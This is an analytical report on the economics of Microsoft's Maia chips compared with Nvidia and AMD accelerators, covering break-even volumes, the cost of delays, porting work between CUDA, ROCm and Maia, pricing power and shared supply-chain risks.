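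If Microsoft makes a million chips, the plan Reuters described for 2027, the design cost comes to $1,500 per chip. Microsoft would spend $13.5 billion instead of $24 billion, and would still save money if each Maia chip had little more than a third of a GPU's output. At that volume, whether Microsoft saves money depends mainly on how Maia's performance and production cost compare with what suppliers offer.

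Small changes in those values have a large effect on the break-even point:

| Change from the illustration | Saving per chip | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,000 | 125,000 |
| r = 0.93, the ratio of Maia 300's memory bandwidth to Rubin's | $25,200 | About 60,000 |
| r = 0.39, the ratio of their FP4 speeds | $3,600 | About 417,000 |
| Supplier's price falls to $30,000 | $6,000 | 250,000 |
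| Production cost rises to $18,000 | $6,000 | 250,000 |

The second and third rows show why Microsoft would want to use Maia mainly for decode. Maia 300 comes close to Rubin's output if prompts are short or the rack already holds most of their context, but it falls well behind if users keep sending long new documents. The fourth row shows that Microsoft gains less from Maia when GPUs are cheaper, so competition from AMD could weaken the case for Maia while saving Microsoft money on GPU purchases.

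The illustration is more favourable than Microsoft's claim for Maia 200. If performance per dollar is 30% better, rp is 1.3 times c. With c at $12,000, the saving is $3,600 per chip, and the break-even volume is again about 417,000. Microsoft's comparison may include electricity and buildings, which cost much the same for any chip and would hide part of the saving on the chip itself. It may also include a share of the design cost. Nobody outside the company can calculate the real break-even point from the 30% without knowing what Microsoft counted.

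The formula also omits running costs. If Maia produces more tokens per watt, Microsoft saves on electricity, and at a site with a fixed power supply it can sell more output. But Microsoft has to keep paying engineers to adapt new models to Maia, while Nvidia and AMD do this work for their own chips partly at their own expense.

The saving also applies only where Maia replaces GPUs that Microsoft would otherwise have bought. Microsoft would save almost nothing by moving work off GPUs it leases on take-or-pay terms, so Maia makes most sense for new capacity.

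### What a delay costs

If a Maia chip is late, it competes with better GPUs. Suppose Microsoft plans for a relative output r of 0.6, but by the time the chip is ready, suppliers sell a GPU with 1.5 times the output for the same $40,000. Then r falls to 0.4 and the break-even volume triples to 375,000. If the new GPU has twice the output, r falls to 0.3 and rp is $12,000, which equals the cost of making the Maia chip, so Microsoft never recovers the design cost. If suppliers charge more for the better GPU, Microsoft loses less of its saving, because the saving depends on the price per unit of output.

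Microsoft received its first production Vera Rubin racks from Nvidia in August 2026, seven months after Maia 200 launched. Maia 200 has about 36% of a Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth and 29% of its FP4 speed. At the illustrative prices, it breaks even against Rubin at 625,000 chips if memory bandwidth limits its output, and never breaks even if arithmetic speed does. Rubin probably costs more than earlier GPUs, so Maia 200's actual position is likely better than this. Even so, each month of delay in 2025 shortened the time Maia 200 had to compete with GPUs closer to its own speed.

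A delay also reduces the number of chips that Microsoft can use before the next generation replaces them. If it had planned to install 20,000 a month, a six-month delay would mean 120,000 fewer chips. At a saving of $12,000 each, Microsoft would lose $1.44 billion in savings, almost as much as the design cost. It would also have to pay its engineers for the extra months. If that added $300 million to the design cost, the break-even volume would rise from 125,000 to 150,000 chips, which is small compared with the other two effects.

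The amounts are larger for Maia 300. If Microsoft installed half a million chips in 2027 instead of a million, it would forgo about $6 billion in savings at the illustrative values. It would also have to find other accelerators at short notice or leave customers waiting. Microsoft has good reason to keep ordering from Nvidia and AMD until it has Maia 300 running in large numbers. Maia 200's late arrival strengthens the case for doing so, although Microsoft now has a working chip, network and software to build on.

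### Access to OpenAI's designs

Microsoft can also draw on OpenAI's chip designs. OpenAI is developing its own accelerators with Broadcom, and in October 2025 the two companies announced plans for 10 gigawatts of them. In November 2025, Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's work on chips and systems except consumer hardware. Microsoft had also shared some of its own designs to help OpenAI start. Nadella planned first to build the systems that OpenAI designed for itself, and then to extend them for Microsoft's purposes.

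Maia 300 probably draws little on OpenAI's chip designs. Its own design must have been well advanced by late 2025 for Microsoft to plan production in 2027, so a later Maia chip is more likely to benefit. OpenAI knows how its future models will work before anyone else, and its engineers can choose memory and number formats to suit them. Microsoft runs many of those models in its products, which makes OpenAI's designs more useful to it than to most other companies.

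If OpenAI's work reduced the design cost in the illustration from $1.5 billion to $1 billion, the break-even volume would fall from 125,000 chips to about 83,000. Across a million chips, however, the saving would be only $500 per chip. Microsoft would gain much more if the designs helped it finish a chip six months earlier or get more output from it. The designs would not give Microsoft more memory or factory capacity, and OpenAI would need both for its own chips at the same time.

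## How work is divided and moved among the three kinds of chip

Microsoft is moving its own products to Maia, rents Nvidia and AMD machines to customers, and appears to rely on Nvidia for large training runs. *Ignite 2026*, an Azure executive's account of the platform's new hardware (Kishan, 2026), describes the principle as matching infrastructure to each stage of the work. Engineers can move a model from one kind of chip to another, but they may have to rewrite some of its code, check its answers and tune it before it runs well.

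### What decides where a workload runs

Training and inference work best on different machines. A large training run keeps thousands of accelerators exchanging data for weeks, and much of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers. Maia 200 is slow at 16-bit arithmetic and has no separate network for training clusters. Helios could handle training, since AMD (2026) described it in July as designed for training and fine-tuning as well as inference, but Microsoft has presented it only as an inference system.

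The boundary between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning. The model's attempts at each task are inference, so Maia or Helios could run them while Nvidia GPUs adjust the weights. Engineers would have to copy the new weights to the inference chips after each round. Both kinds of chip would also have to calculate nearly the same probabilities. Otherwise, the attempts would in effect come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

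Memory matters most when a model runs on only a few accelerators. Two MI455X accelerators can hold a trillion-weight model at four bits per weight and have 364 gigabytes left for conversations, while two Maia 300 chips would have 76. Microsoft can spread the model over more Maia chips, so memory affects the cost of running it more than whether it can run.

Software is often the strictest limit on which chip a customer can use when renting a machine. Spheron, a GPU rental company, considers AMD's software close to Nvidia's for models that run on PyTorch with vLLM or SGLang. PyTorch is the most common toolkit for building models, and vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs that serve them to users. Spheron advises customers to stay with Nvidia if they depend on TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving software, or FlashAttention 3, a fast routine for the attention step. Customers who buy only a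 model's answers don't depend on either, because Microsoft supplies all the software.

### The division that Microsoft's statements suggest

Microsoft has not published a full plan for dividing work among the three kinds of chip. The table combines what Microsoft and its partners have announced with inferences from those announcements.

| Work | Likely hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training large models | Mainly Nvidia | Inferred: Microsoft describes Helios and Maia as inference systems |
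| Synthetic data and reinforcement learning for Microsoft's MAI models | Maia 200, with GPUs for updating the weights | Maia's role stated; the GPUs' role inferred |
| Copilot and Microsoft's other products | Increasingly Maia | Stated as a goal, without a date |
| OpenAI models sold through Foundry | Maia and GPUs | Maia's role stated; the continued use of GPUs inferred |
| Claude models on Azure | Nvidia, perhaps AMD later | Nvidia stated in 2025; AMD inferred from Anthropic's own AMD contract |
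| Open models on Foundry Managed Compute | AMD's MI300X now, Helios later | Stated |
| Customers' own software on rented machines | Nvidia or AMD | Stated |

The first row is the least certain. Azure's largest published training benchmark ran on Nvidia's GB200, but companies choose their benchmark entries and need not reveal where they train their own models. In November, Microsoft (2026) also recommended its AMD MI300X virtual machines to customers who want to train or fine-tune their own models. Each machine has eight accelerators, so the recommendation is better evidence of AMD's role in small training jobs than in frontier ones.

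Costa (2026) gives a similar interpretation of the strategy in *Microsoft's AI Power Play*. In his reading, Microsoft uses Nvidia chips where Nvidia's software and developer community add the most, and Maia where it knows the workload well enough to design for it. He also points out that Microsoft can adapt its MAI models and Maia chips to each other. It has less opportunity to do this with a customer's model, which may change without notice.

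Microsoft has concentrated on using Maia for its own services, which limits the number of models its engineers must support. DeMichillie (2026), in *Maia 200 Aims to Lower AI Inference Costs*, a report for Directions on Microsoft, instead judged the chip most useful to customers running their own custom models. These customers could gain from cheaper inference, but they would have to adapt their models to Maia.

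### Whether Helios and Maia compete for the same work

Microsoft bought Helios for large-scale inference in July, and in October it named Maia as the future main inference system for its own products and services. That scope limits the overlap between the two plans. Azure customers will be able to rent Helios as ND MI455X v7, but Microsoft has announced no comparable machine with Maia 300.

Microsoft had its first Helios racks online by early November 2026, and Maia 300 goes into production in 2027. If Maia 300 is as late as Maia 200 was, Microsoft can run more of its own work on Helios in the meantime and later rent those racks to customers, who already know how to use AMD's software.

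Maia and Helios still overlap in Microsoft's own services. AMD said in July that Helios would serve Microsoft as well as outside AI companies, and both chips have a role in Foundry. When both are available in large numbers, Microsoft will probably fill its Maia chips with its own work first, since it can do little else with them, and offer more of its Helios capacity to customers. This is an inference from the two chips' uses, and Microsoft has not announced such a priority.

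The October plan has not visibly displaced Helios. A month later, Microsoft still described MI455X accelerators as coming to Azure and said it was working with AMD to fit the whole system into its data centres without rebuilding them. An order for the generation after Helios would be stronger evidence that Microsoft wants to keep AMD chips in its fleet permanently, because Microsoft could place that order with Maia 300 already running.

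### From CUDA to ROCm or Maia

CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, includes a programming language, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines. ROCm is AMD's open-source equivalent, and Microsoft provides a software development kit (SDK) for Maia. The three are similar at the level where developers describe a model, but differ more at the lower levels, where programs control the hardware.

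| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the model | PyTorch | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Serving it to users | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | vLLM, SGLang | Microsoft's inference software |
| Writing routines at a high level | Triton | Triton | Maia's Triton compiler |
| Writing routines close to the hardware | CUDA C++ | HIP | NPL |
| Exchanging data between chips | NCCL | RCCL | MCCL |

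#### Framework support

A PyTorch program lists operations, such as "multiply these two tables of numbers", without specifying how a particular chip should perform them. PyTorch passes each instruction to a library for the hardware in use. To move a simple model to AMD, an engineer installs the ROCm version of PyTorch and runs the same program. That version accepts "cuda" as the device name, so developers do not have to change the name in their code.

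A service with many users also needs a program such as vLLM, which groups requests into batches and manages the stored context of each conversation. AMD announced in January 2026 that ROCm had become a "first-class platform" in vLLM. The open-source distributor Hugging Face has used Azure's MI300X machines to test its libraries automatically as they change. Without such tests, an update written for Nvidia could break the AMD version without anyone noticing until a customer tried to use it.

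Software that supports one accelerator may not support a whole rack. SemiAnalysis found this in July when it tried to spread a model's experts across many MI455X GPUs using publicly available software.

Maia developers also start from PyTorch, according to Dighe and Levin. Their description of the SDK does not mention vLLM, so a company that built its service around vLLM might have to replace more of its software to run on Maia than on AMD. Microsoft avoids this problem in its own products because it controls the software that serves them.

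#### Rewriting low-level routines

Kernels are the small programs that do the arithmetic on an accelerator. PyTorch comes with kernels for common operations, but companies often write their own to make a model faster. These custom kernels depend on details of the chip and are usually the hardest part to move.

AMD (2026) divides migration into three cases. Programs that use only modern frameworks need no code changes. Those that depend on a specialised Nvidia library need small changes to call an open ROCm equivalent. Engineers must convert custom CUDA kernels to HIP, AMD's similar programming language, but can do so one kernel at a time. AMD's tools can replace many CUDA commands automatically because the HIP versions have almost the same names and functions.

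A converted kernel may run slowly or give wrong results. An accelerator runs its threads, which are parallel sequences of instructions, in fixed groups. Nvidia's groups have 32 threads, while those on AMD's MI300X have 64. Suppose each thread in a group holds one number and the kernel has to add them up. It can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes five steps for 32 numbers and six for 64. A kernel that always stops after five steps would return only part of the sum on the MI300X.

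According to cloudstreet-dev, a guide to GPU programming, code tuned for groups of 32 threads may need different block sizes to run well on groups of 64, even if it produces correct results. AMD lists execution in groups of 32 among Helios's features, which should reduce this problem. But engineers who have already tuned kernels for the MI300X may have to revise them for the newer chip.

Triton avoids some of this work. Programmers use the language to describe operations on whole blocks of numbers, and a compiler divides them among threads. The same Triton kernel can in principle run on all three kinds of chip, although the best block size may differ. For more control on Maia, engineers can use Microsoft's Nested Parallel Language (NPL) to decide which data stays in the chip's fast SRAM and when it moves. A kernel written that way could be very fast but would be of little use on a GPU.

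The Maia SDK also includes a simulator, which lets engineers prepare models before they have the chip. Microsoft reported that it had models running on Maia 200 within days of receiving the first chips, so the simulator seems to have worked well for that step. Adding Maia 200 to more products has taken longer, which suggests that getting a model running was only a small part of the work, though a chip shortage could also explain the delay.

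#### Checking that the answers stay the same

Two chips that both work correctly can give slightly different results because they round numbers as they calculate. The BF16 format has no number between 256 and 258. If a chip calculates 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right and rounds after each step, it gets 256 after each addition. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 258. Accelerators usually keep more digits while adding, which makes such errors smaller, but different chips still add long lists of numbers in different orders.

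These differences can change a model's text. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and a tiny change can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. Once the chips produce different tokens, the rest of their answers may also differ. If the chips differ on one token in 10,000, about 10% of 1,000-token answers will contain at least one difference, as will 63% of 10,000-token answers from reasoning models. Engineers therefore cannot require identical answers from the chips.

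Engineers can instead check each kernel against a slower, more exact version, compare next-token probabilities on a fixed set of texts, and run the whole model on a benchmark. Small losses of quality are hard to detect with benchmarks. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, engineers would need about 12,800 questions on each chip to distinguish a one-point drop from chance at the usual level of statistical significance. That figure assumes each chip gets different questions, and it falls if they get the same ones. Maia's SDK includes a validation suite for models with weights converted to smaller number formats, a change that makes a loss of quality more likely.

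Anthropic ran into this difficulty in 2025, when it was serving Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips and users complained of worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, described three overlapping faults. One was a routing error that sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. This error could have happened with a single kind of chip.

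The other two involved TPUs. A faulty setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and a compiler bug occasionally made the system discard the most probable token. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the decline, and the causes were harder to find because the symptoms varied by hardware. The problems lasted for weeks even though Anthropic had a great deal of experience serving models on several kinds of chip. It did not publish what they cost. Microsoft faces the same kind of risk if it runs one OpenAI model on Maia, Nvidia and AMD hardware.

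#### Tuning

A model that gives good answers may still be too slow. Engineers have to choose the number format, the size of each batch and the number of accelerators that share the model, and then find the kernels that take the most time. The best choices for an Nvidia rack may work poorly on Helios.

A fairly small gap in software can cancel a sizeable advantage in hardware. Suppose Helios has 20% more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's rack, and bandwidth limits the speed of both. If Nvidia's software uses 85% of its rack's bandwidth and AMD's software uses only 70% of Helios's, Helios will be about 1% slower. AMD's software would need to use about 71% to match Nvidia.

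Microsoft described how its engineers and AMD's tuned the DeepSeek models for AMD GPUs. They adjusted SGLang's kernels and worked on running prefill and decode on separate machines. They also added multi-token prediction, which drafts several tokens and checks them together. This can produce more than one token each time the weights are read. Bing engineers also contributed kernels. Microsoft called the project an ongoing partnership and planned to extend it to other models, which indicates that tuning is recurring work.

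#### Operation

Once a model is running, the operator has to distribute requests, install updates and replace faulty machines. Microsoft designed Maia 200 to use the same scheduling and monitoring tools as Azure's GPUs. Dighe and Levin write that operators can move work between the two kinds of chip without rewriting the software that manages it. Helios works with Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used job schedulers, but it also has AMD's own software for managing the network inside the rack. Even if the same tools monitor every system, Azure's engineers need to know how each one fails.

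A mixed fleet may also need more spare capacity. If Microsoft splits a service into three equal groups that cannot share work, and demand in each varies independently, the service needs about 1.7 times (the square root of three) as much spare capacity as it would in a single pool. A service that needed 10% spare capacity would then need about 17%. Microsoft can avoid this by preparing the same model for all three kinds of chip and sending each request wherever there is room, but it then has to pay to port the model to each kind and test it there.

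### How Foundry hides the chip

A business that uses a model through Foundry sends text to Azure and receives text back. Its program contains the model's name but no CUDA, HIP or NPL code, so Microsoft can move the model from Nvidia to Maia overnight without the customer changing the program. Azure customers can also buy computing in ways that give them more control but require them to do more of the work.

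| What the customer buys | Who chooses the chip | Who manages the model's software |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model in Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Foundry Managed Compute | The customer | Microsoft |
| A virtual machine | The customer | The customer |

In Managed Compute, the customer picks an open model and pays by the GPU-hour for reserved MI300X accelerators. Microsoft cites a Signal65 test in which models from the gpt-oss, Gemma and GLM families were ready to use in 14 to 24 minutes, without any tuning of the serving software. This is good evidence that moving a popular open model to AMD can be easy for the customer. But engineers at Microsoft, AMD and the open-source projects had already done the difficult work, and the test covers an accelerator that has been on Azure since 2024, so it does not show how long the same models would take to prepare for Helios.

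Foundry cannot hide every difference between chips, so customers may notice slower answers or changes in how the model behaves. A bank or hospital that has tested a model carefully may want to repeat those tests after a change of hardware. Microsoft could reduce complaints by moving a small share of requests first and comparing the results. For most customers, though, a new version of the model will change its answers far more than a new chip will.

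Microsoft can move the requests of thousands of customers at once by porting one popular model in Foundry. Work on virtual machines moves only if the customer running it decides that AMD is worth the effort. Microsoft calls customer choice a core design principle of Azure, and customers can choose to stay with Nvidia.

### What a move costs

Neither Microsoft nor AMD has published the cost of moving a large model from one kind of chip to another, and it varies too much for one figure to be useful. The cost matters less when the model will run on more computing capacity. If 20 engineers each cost $500,000 a year and the move takes them three months, it would cost $2.5 million. At Jensen Huang's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, 100 megawatts of capacity costs $5 billion to build, so the move would add 0.05%.

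A small company has a harder decision. Suppose it rents eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, or about $210,000 a year, and could save 20% by moving to AMD. If the move took two engineers a month, it would cost about $83,000, which the company would need two years to recover. By then it would probably want a newer GPU. If its model runs on standard software and takes only a day or two to move, the company would recover the cost within a few months.

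Microsoft has tried to reduce this work. A Microsoft employee said the company had built toolkits to convert CUDA models to ROCm for accelerators such as the MI300X, Wccftech reported. The employee also mentioned many inquiries about Microsoft's plans for AMD's later chips. Wccftech thought the tools probably used an established method, such as a compatibility layer that translates a program's CUDA commands as it runs. ZLUDA, an existing tool, works this way and does not require developers to rewrite the whole program.

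A translation layer is most useful for getting a program to run. It cannot by itself choose the best block sizes for the new chip or decide how to spread a model over a 72-GPU rack. The employee gave no figures for how many models Microsoft had converted or how fast they ran, so the remark is evidence that Microsoft is interested in AMD, but not that switching takes little work.

AI systems that write kernels could lower the cost further. In August 2025, AMD introduced GEAK, an agent that writes Triton kernels for its GPUs. It runs each attempt, reads the errors and measured speed, and revises the code. AMD's paper on GEAK reported correct kernels for up to 63% of a benchmark's tasks and speedups of up to 2.59 times over the reference versions. Coding models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what such agents can do now.

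Kernels suit this approach because a computer can check their output and speed, so an agent can make hundreds of attempts without human help. The checks still have to cover unusual inputs, because a kernel with a rare fault like Anthropic's compiler bug could pass thousands of tests and then spoil a small share of users' answers. As code becomes cheaper to write, testing also makes up more of the cost of moving work to another chip.

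Nvidia can use the same kind of agent to improve its own kernels, so AMD will not necessarily catch up in speed. But Nvidia also benefits from the large amount of existing code that runs only on CUDA, and that advantage shrinks if agents can translate the code easily. Maia could gain even more than AMD, because few developers outside Microsoft know how to program it.

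## What a second supplier changes in price, delivery and risk

As moving a model to AMD becomes cheaper, Microsoft can more credibly threaten to buy less from Nvidia. This has had little visible effect on price so far, because Nvidia and AMD can both sell everything they make. A second supplier can also deliver accelerators when Nvidia's are late, and it protects Microsoft against some problems within Nvidia itself. AMD should help more with delivery than with price, but it depends on the same factories and memory makers as Nvidia and Microsoft's Maia chips.

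### How an alternative limits Nvidia's price

Suppose an AMD accelerator costs $30,000, Microsoft spends $2,000 per accelerator on adapting its software, and the accelerator produces 0.9 times as much output as Nvidia's. Microsoft would pay $32,000 for 0.9 units of output, or about $35,600 per unit. Nvidia's chip is therefore worth at most about $35,600 to Microsoft, provided that AMD can deliver enough. In general:

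highest price for Nvidia's chip = (a + s) / r

Here a is AMD's price, s is the cost of switching per accelerator, and r is the output of AMD's accelerator relative to Nvidia's.

These values are illustrative, and real prices for rack-scale systems are much higher. On Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put the company's revenue from Vera Rubin at about $40 billion per gigawatt (FactSet transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). At 2,500 watts per GPU, that is about $100,000 per GPU, including its share of the CPUs and networks. The formula works the same way at any price.

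| Change from the illustration | Highest price for Nvidia's chip |
|---|---|
| None | $35,600 |
| Switching costs nothing | $33,300 |
| Switching costs $8,000 per accelerator | $42,200 |
| AMD's accelerator produces 0.7 times the output | $45,700 |
| AMD's accelerator produces 1.1 times the output | $29,100 |
| AMD's price falls to $25,000 | $30,000 |

Software affects both s and r, so AMD's software progress can matter as much as a price cut. According to Eastmoney, AMD reported in November that one Anthropic engineer had used Claude to get the company's latest model running well on MI355X accelerators in a weekend. If that were typical, s would be close to zero for a large buyer. But the MI355X is an older accelerator, and the same job may take longer on a Helios rack.

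### When electricity is the limit

The formula assumes that Microsoft can make up for slower accelerators by buying more of them. It cannot do this at a site with a fixed power supply, where the lost output may cost Microsoft more than the chips do.

Suppose both accelerators use the same power, and Nvidia's would earn Microsoft $120,000 over its life after running costs. AMD's would earn $108,000, or $12,000 less. Microsoft could then pay up to $44,000 for Nvidia's chip, which is $12,000 more than the $32,000 that AMD's costs with switching. If V is what Nvidia's chip earns, the highest price is:

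a + s + (1 − r) × V

The purchase price matters less as Microsoft earns more from each chip, which can also help AMD. If AMD's accelerator produced 1.1 times the output for the same power, Nvidia's chip would be worth only $20,000 to Microsoft. On paper, Helios leads Vera Rubin by at most about 10% per watt, and less efficient software could cancel that lead.

A slower accelerator would also make poorer use of the building. Huang estimated in August that a gigawatt of data centre now costs $60 billion, which leaves about $20 billion for everything other than Nvidia's hardware. Microsoft would have to spend much of that $20 billion whichever accelerator it chose.

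### When AMD's supply is small

AMD can hold Nvidia's price down only if it can supply a large part of the market. Suppose Microsoft needs the output of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, which cost Nvidia $10,000 each to make and would sell for $45,000 each without competition. By cutting its price to $35,600, Nvidia would keep the whole order and earn $2.56 billion above its production costs. But if AMD can deliver only 10,000 accelerators, enough to replace 9,000 Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia can earn $3.19 billion by keeping its price at $45,000 and losing those sales. AMD would have to deliver about 30,000 accelerators, or 27% of the output Microsoft needs, before Nvidia earned more by cutting its price.

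Nvidia said on its November earnings call that it charges all customers the same prices, according to Eastmoney. If so, it cannot offer Microsoft a lower price without offering it to everyone. A 5% cut for all customers would have reduced Nvidia's revenue by about $5.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, which is more than AMD's accelerators brought in during its own third quarter. They made up less than half of AMD's $8.5 billion data-centre revenue, or less than $4.3 billion.

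The same comparison for 2027 is only a little better for AMD. Nvidia has raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). That implies revenue of about $740 billion. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the data-centre part of that revenue would equal roughly 17 gigawatts, compared with about 3 gigawatts of planned AMD deployments. AMD would supply about 15% of the two companies' combined gigawatts, well below the 27% in the illustration.

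The price cap barely applies when Nvidia and AMD are both sold out. If Microsoft refuses Nvidia's price, another customer takes the GPUs, and AMD has no spare accelerators to offer instead. In August, Nvidia expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028. Its customers' forecasts pointed to 100% growth that year, more than it could supply. Rental prices also reflect the shortage. According to Nvidia, some customers have renewed leases on Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, at up to twice the original price, and rents for the B300 have risen by more than 60% since its launch.

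In these conditions, prices depend more on what buyers can earn from an accelerator than on what the alternative costs. AMD can still bring prices down by adding to total supply, but Microsoft would share that benefit with every other buyer.

### Whether competition has lowered prices

If AMD had forced Nvidia to cut its prices, Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) should have fallen, unless those costs had fallen too. Morningstar put Nvidia's adjusted margin at 75% in October 2023, before AMD had sold many AI accelerators. Nvidia reported 73.4% two years later, 75.0% for the quarter to July 2026, and 74.8% for the following quarter, the first after the Azure deal.

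| Nvidia's fiscal period | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Quarter to October 2023 | 75% (adjusted) |
| Quarter to October 2024 | 74.6% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 72.4% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 73.4% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 74.9% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% |
| Quarter to January 2027 | 71–72% (forecast) |
| Year to January 2028 | 72–73% (forecast) |

These figures cover the whole company. The margin on data-centre products alone was higher, at 78% in fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to S&P Global (2025), and analysts expected 74% for fiscal 2026. S&P Global linked Nvidia's lower margins in that period to the start of Blackwell production, not to competition.

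The forecast fall is also poor evidence of competition. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, attributed it to memory prices, which had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year". Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* gave the same explanation. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) reported Huang as saying that Nvidia had absorbed cost increases and then decided to reset expectations all at once.

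Nvidia is raising its prices. Kress said customers would start paying the increases in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins around the end of January 2027. In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) also linked the new pricing to rising costs.

The margins allow a rough estimate of the price increase. If a product sells for $100 and its margin falls from 75% to 71.5%, its cost has risen from $25 to $28.50. To raise the margin to 72.5% at that cost, Nvidia would have to charge about $103.60. If memory becomes more expensive, as Kress expects, the increase would have to be larger. Changes in the product mix could also alter the result.

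Nvidia would still not be passing on enough of the increase to restore its 75% margin, perhaps partly because AMD and the hyperscalers' own chips give customers an alternative. Without them, Nvidia might have raised its prices sooner or further, but whether it would have cannot be determined from its margin.

Competition can also affect payment terms and product performance. Nvidia has given some large customers with good credit more time to pay. If a customer borrows at 5%, an extra 30 days is worth about 0.4% of the price, or $40 million on a $10 billion order, which is small compared with Nvidia's margin. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had increased Vera Rubin's performance to discourage hyperscalers from choosing AMD. If so, Nvidia responded with a better product instead of a lower price, and Microsoft benefits even if it buys no AMD hardware.

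Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers and is guaranteeing part of some customers' financing. Both make its hardware easier to afford without lowering its price. Microsoft can borrow cheaply on its own, so it gains little from such support. AMD has made the most visible price concession in the market by issuing warrants to Meta and OpenAI.

Nvidia has room to cut prices if AMD becomes a larger threat. It could cut them by about 43% before its gross margin fell to AMD's third-quarter level of 56%, a figure that includes PC chips and other products. Kress was confident about Nvidia's pricing in November but did not rule out adjusting it in response to competition, according to Eastmoney. Microsoft could therefore save a lot, but Nvidia has little reason to lower prices before supply catches up with demand.

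### Protection against late deliveries

A second supplier makes it less likely that Microsoft's whole order will be late. Suppose each supplier has a 20% chance of being six months late. With one supplier, Microsoft has a 20% chance of receiving nothing on time. If it splits the order equally between two suppliers whose problems are unrelated, that chance falls to 4%, but there is a 32% chance that half the order will be late. On average, 20% of the hardware is late in both cases.

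A new supplier may deliver late more often. If its chance of delay is 40%, the average share of late hardware rises to 30%, but the chance that everything is late is still only 8%. Microsoft could reasonably accept more frequent small delays to avoid a complete stop. However, AMD probably supplies much less than half of Microsoft's accelerators, so a serious delay at Nvidia would still hold up most of them.

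Microsoft should expect more trouble with Helios than with Vera Rubin in 2027, because AMD has less experience with rack-scale systems than Nvidia. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. Huang recalled that Nvidia had to reinvent its supply chain and rewrite much of its software for the first of its 72-GPU racks. AMD is doing this work now with Helios, though it reported in November that production was growing as planned.

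Microsoft also depends on how Nvidia distributes its GPUs during a shortage. Nvidia said in November that it gives priority to customers whose buildings and financing are ready. Microsoft has the money, but some of its leased data centres are late, so Nvidia could supply other customers first. AMD gives Microsoft another source if that happens, but GPUs from either supplier are of little use at a site without power or cooling.

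Microsoft's protection against an Nvidia delay comes from the Helios racks it has already ordered, not from the option to order more, because it would have to reserve AMD accelerators well in advance. Lisa Su said in November that AMD already knew which data centres its 2027 GPUs were going to, as Kovar reported. If Nvidia were six months late, AMD would therefore have few accelerators to divert to Microsoft. Other Nvidia customers would be asking for them at the same time, and AMD has multi-gigawatt contracts with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to fulfil.

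### The suppliers that all three chips share

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the main processors for Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft's Maia. It produces the Venice CPUs in Helios on its 2-nanometre process, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft will use AMD’s AI-optimized Helios racks in Azure* (2026). Maia 300 also uses a 2-nanometre process. More Helios racks and Maia chips could therefore require the same production lines, even though Microsoft plans to use both as alternatives to Nvidia.

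An accelerator also needs advanced packaging, which joins its chiplets and memory stacks into one component with very dense wiring. TSMC does much of this work too. In November, AMD named packaging, silicon wafers, HBM and substrates (the bases that connect a packaged chip to its circuit board) as limits on its growth. An earthquake or a military blockade of Taiwan could stop deliveries from all three of Microsoft's sources.

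The memory comes from only three major makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia's Rubin, AMD's MI455X and Microsoft's Maia 300 all use 36-gigabyte stacks of HBM4, so their suppliers face requests for very similar products. Rough estimates for 2027 show how much they will need:

| Accelerator | Basis of the estimate | HBM4 stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 17 gigawatts, 2,500 watts and 8 stacks per GPU | About 55 million |
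| MI455X | 3 gigawatts, about 3,000 watts and 12 stacks per GPU | About 12 million |
| Maia 300 | One million chips with 8 stacks each | 8 million |

The Rubin estimate is probably too high because Nvidia will also sell older GPUs with a different type of memory. The Maia figure depends on a plan Microsoft has not confirmed.

Helios needs a lot of memory, which is a drawback when memory is scarce. A thousand terabytes of HBM4 is enough for about 32 Helios racks or 48 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. On current specifications, the 48 Vera Rubin racks would have about a quarter more memory bandwidth and 30% more arithmetic speed than the 32 Helios racks. If memory were the only limit, moving stacks from Nvidia to AMD could therefore reduce the industry's total computing capacity. However, AMD runs each stack more slowly, so it might be able to use some that are too slow for Rubin, and the two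 companies would not compete for those.

More expensive memory also weakens AMD's effect on Nvidia's price. If HBM costs $15 a gigabyte, an MI455X contains $6,480 worth and a Rubin GPU $4,320 worth. A 50% increase would add $3,240 to the cost of AMD's chip and $2,160 to the cost of Nvidia's. If AMD passed on the whole increase, Nvidia could raise its price by more than its own added cost before AMD became the cheaper choice. In the first illustration, Nvidia's highest price would rise by $3,600, to about $39,200.

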